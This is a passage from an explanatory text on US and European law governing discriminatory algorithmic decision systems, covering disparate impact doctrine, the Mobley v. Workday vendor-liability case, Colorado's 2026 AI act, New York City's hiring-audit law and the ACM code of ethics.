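At the third step, the applicants must produce an alternative they have never seen. Only the firm's engineers would know about Screen 2, and they would not have built it if they stopped at the first model that worked. The employer can also argue that it never refused an alternative because nobody offered one. American courts thus consider alternatives without clearly requiring anyone to look for them, though guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 advised employers to do so when they validate a test. Black and colleagues would go further and require an employer to show at the second step that it searched. They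 argue that an employer can hardly call a model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have turned up an equally accurate and less discriminatory one.

That change would put the burden on those who can search. A court can also judge whether a firm searched reasonably hard much more easily than whether it found the best available model, which even an honest search may miss. European law already takes a similar approach, since an organisation defending a rule under the race equality directive must prove that the rule was an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim.

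Title VII also limits what engineers may do about a disparity once they find it. The 1991 amendments forbid employers to use different cut-offs for different races or sexes on employment tests, so employers cannot apply the remedy that worked in Kansas's mental health programme to a hiring test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out a firefighters' exam after seeing that few minority candidates would be promoted. The Court added that employers may still consider how to design a test to be fair to everyone before they give it. An engineer who wants to compare 100 versions of a screen should therefore do so before the screen scores any real applicants.

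Age discrimination claims are easier for employers to defend against. The employer needs only to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court has held that the employer doesn't have to consider whether another method would have done less harm.

Disparate impact law covers the outcomes of one organisation's practices, including the separate steps in its decisions. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam that Black candidates failed more often, then made up for it by promoting more of the Black candidates who passed. The Supreme Court held that a fair final result did not excuse the unfair exam. On that reasoning, a company can't defend a screen that fails the four-fifths test for one job by pointing to acceptable figures over all its jobs, which was the pattern in pymetrics's data. The employer is liable, but federal appeals courts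 have generally held that individual employees are not, so a rejected applicant generally can't sue the engineer who kept Screen 1.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as they could. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed or narrowed three protections in the rules that implement the federal law on equal access to credit. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued to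 reverse the change (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

The federal retreat leaves the law on employers nearly unchanged but makes it much harder to enforce. An order to agencies cannot repeal Title VII, and rejected applicants can still sue. However, applicants often don't know that a model scored them, whereas a regulator can demand a company's records before anyone has proved a violation.

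### Can the vendor be liable? Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a company that sells personnel systems. He was rejected every time, and in 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Title VII applies to employers and their agents. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in July 2024 that Workday could count as an agent, because employers had allegedly let it reject some candidates and recommend others, which is a traditional part of hiring. The maker of a spreadsheet would not count, even if a recruiter used the spreadsheet to sort applicants.

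The judge widened the case in her latest ruling, on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when it screens people in other states and countries, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. The judge also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out people based on "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

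The claim about gaps is close to Leila's problem. Federal law does not generally protect people for having been carers, but people who have been seriously ill have the same gaps in their CVs. If the argument succeeds, a screen that marks down both groups could be unlawful because of its effect on people who have been ill.

Workday replied in November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It has asked the judge not to let applicants sue as nationwide classes and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age claim. Judge Lin will hear both motions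 on 9 March 2027.

Applicants' reports in the lawsuit against Workday can't show whether its software raised the rejection rate, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers reject them. Workday points out that applicants reported the same thing, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Testing the software's effect would require comparing rejection rates by age at both kinds of employer. The data that Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The same gap in the records stops many product teams from testing their own models.

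No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far establish that a developer can't get a discrimination case dismissed at the outset just because its customers made the final decisions.

### Colorado drops the duty to prevent harm

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI and discrimination. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Businesses objected to its requirements for risk management and impact assessments (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*), and the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

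The new act concentrates on information and appeals. Developers have to give deployers a description of the training data, the system's known limitations and instructions for human review. Deployers have to tell people that they use such a system. After a refusal, they have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played, and the person can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the evidence and must not simply defer to the system. However, the deployer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If Marta's five-week wait had counted as a refusal, her explanation could have arrived on day 30.

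A developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, but the act doesn't require it to test for any. The vendor of the rent model would have had to tell the city about the gap because its engineer had measured it. A rival that hadn't measured the gap would have had nothing to report. The AI Act avoids rewarding developers for not testing by requiring the provider to examine its data for bias.

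The act also excludes routine administrative routing and activities related to fraud prevention. A welfare office could argue that sending Marta's form to an investigator falls under one of these exclusions. The argument may fail, but if it succeeds, the act might not cover the models most like those in the Dutch benefits cases, even though it expressly covers public benefits.

The act's most original provision requires courts applying Colorado's existing discrimination laws to divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. Suppose a court awards Marta $10,000 for a discriminatory rejection, and finds the vendor 70% at fault for hiding the gap and the rent fund 30% at fault for its eight-minute reviews. The vendor owes $7,000 and the fund $3,000. The act voids contract clauses that would make the fund pay the vendor's share. This weakens one of Nissenbaum's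 barriers, ownership without liability. But if the vendor has gone bankrupt, Marta may get only $3,000, since the act doesn't make either company responsible for the other's part. A developer is also not liable if a customer used its product in a way the developer never intended or advertised.

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform people and review decisions, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve more months and quotes the attorney general's promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing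 Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over the earlier law. The attorney general's draft still keeps the January date.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The law's text only partly supports this description. Whether the law applies depends on what a decision does to someone, but it does not require anyone to measure whether decisions are equal.

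California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They require more of businesses, which in many cases must choose between letting people opt out beforehand and offering them an appeal to a human afterwards. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the rules cover only systems that substantially replace human judgement. A company can avoid them by having each case reviewed by someone who understands the output and has the power to change the result. That would be a good outcome if the reviewers had enough time. Colorado's law would still apply, because it covers systems that merely assist a decision.

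### New York's audit that nobody can fail

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, regulates the model most directly. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the tool's selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

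The law doesn't set a minimum score for the audit. An employer whose tool selects one group half as often as another can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although the figure gives rejected applicants the first step of a disparate impact case. The audit doesn't cover age, the subject of the largest claim against Workday. It also doesn't test whether the tool can predict who will do the job well, so Narayanan's random scorer would get excellent results.

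The city's rules also apply only if the tool's output outweighs or replaces human judgement, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it uses a tool. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) mentions the law's penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day and a state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants have little way to know that an employer should have published something.

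| Rule | What it regulates | Who has to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The model, and the organisations that build and use it | Developer and deployer | Applies from December 2027 |
| Disparate impact under Title VII | The unequal outcomes of one employer's practices | Employer, and perhaps a vendor acting as its agent | In force, but several federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact |
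| Colorado's act | What organisations tell people, and how people can appeal | Developer and deployer | Applies from January 2027 |
| New York City's audit law | The model's selection rates, through disclosure only | Employer or employment agency | In force, weakly enforced |

### Harms that no rule counts

All these rules apply to one system, one decision or one employer at a time. They don't cover the 600 carers whom all of Leila's customers turned away, because each of the 40 employers can be within the law, and so can the model. The AI Act comes closest, because a provider's plan for monitoring a high-risk system after its sale must include, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. It is doubtful whether 40 customers using the same system would count.

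The case against Workday could offer another route. If a vendor can be liable as the agent of many employers, one lawsuit can cover what its software did for all of them, which a suit against a single employer could not. Workday argues that agency has to be judged job by job. If the judge accepts that argument, the applicants will have to go back to proving harm one rejection at a time.

Discrimination law also protects only certain groups. It mostly doesn't cover irregular hours, poverty or caring for a relative, so Marta would have to show that the people in group A were disproportionately women, for example, or members of an ethnic minority. The rules also don't address the conditions that make a model's mistakes so harmful. A welfare office could satisfy every duty in the table and still stop people's payments for five weeks while it investigates, because a legislature decides what happens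 to applicants in the meantime.

### What professional codes ask of individuals

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, has a code of ethics that covers the people these laws leave out. The code, revised in 2018, applies to each member personally. It tells members to be fair, take action not to discriminate, and thoroughly evaluate a system's effects and risks, with particular care over machine learning. A member who sees signs that a system might do harm must report them. If managers do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary under the code.

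The code therefore applies to the engineer who kept Screen 1 and the product manager who released the rent model, though a tenant or applicant could not easily sue either of them. It also covers lawful harm, so Leila must report the harm to the 600 carers even if no employer broke the law.

The ACM's code is hard to enforce. The ACM can expel a member, but people don't need to be members to build a hiring model, whereas a doctor who loses her licence can't practise. In the experiment that Green cites, reading the code changed nothing, so it probably helps most when an engineer already wants to act and can tell her director that her profession expects the report.

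The AI Act could give such duties some force inside companies. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to record which managers and staff are responsible for each part of the quality process, including data and testing. The law still holds the company liable, but after a failure an inquiry could look up whose job it was to check, much as Thompson proposed. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. If Leila's firm skipped the bias checks on its data, she could tell a regulator and the firm could not lawfully dismiss her for it. But she would have no breach to report if the firm did every check and the carers still got no interviews.
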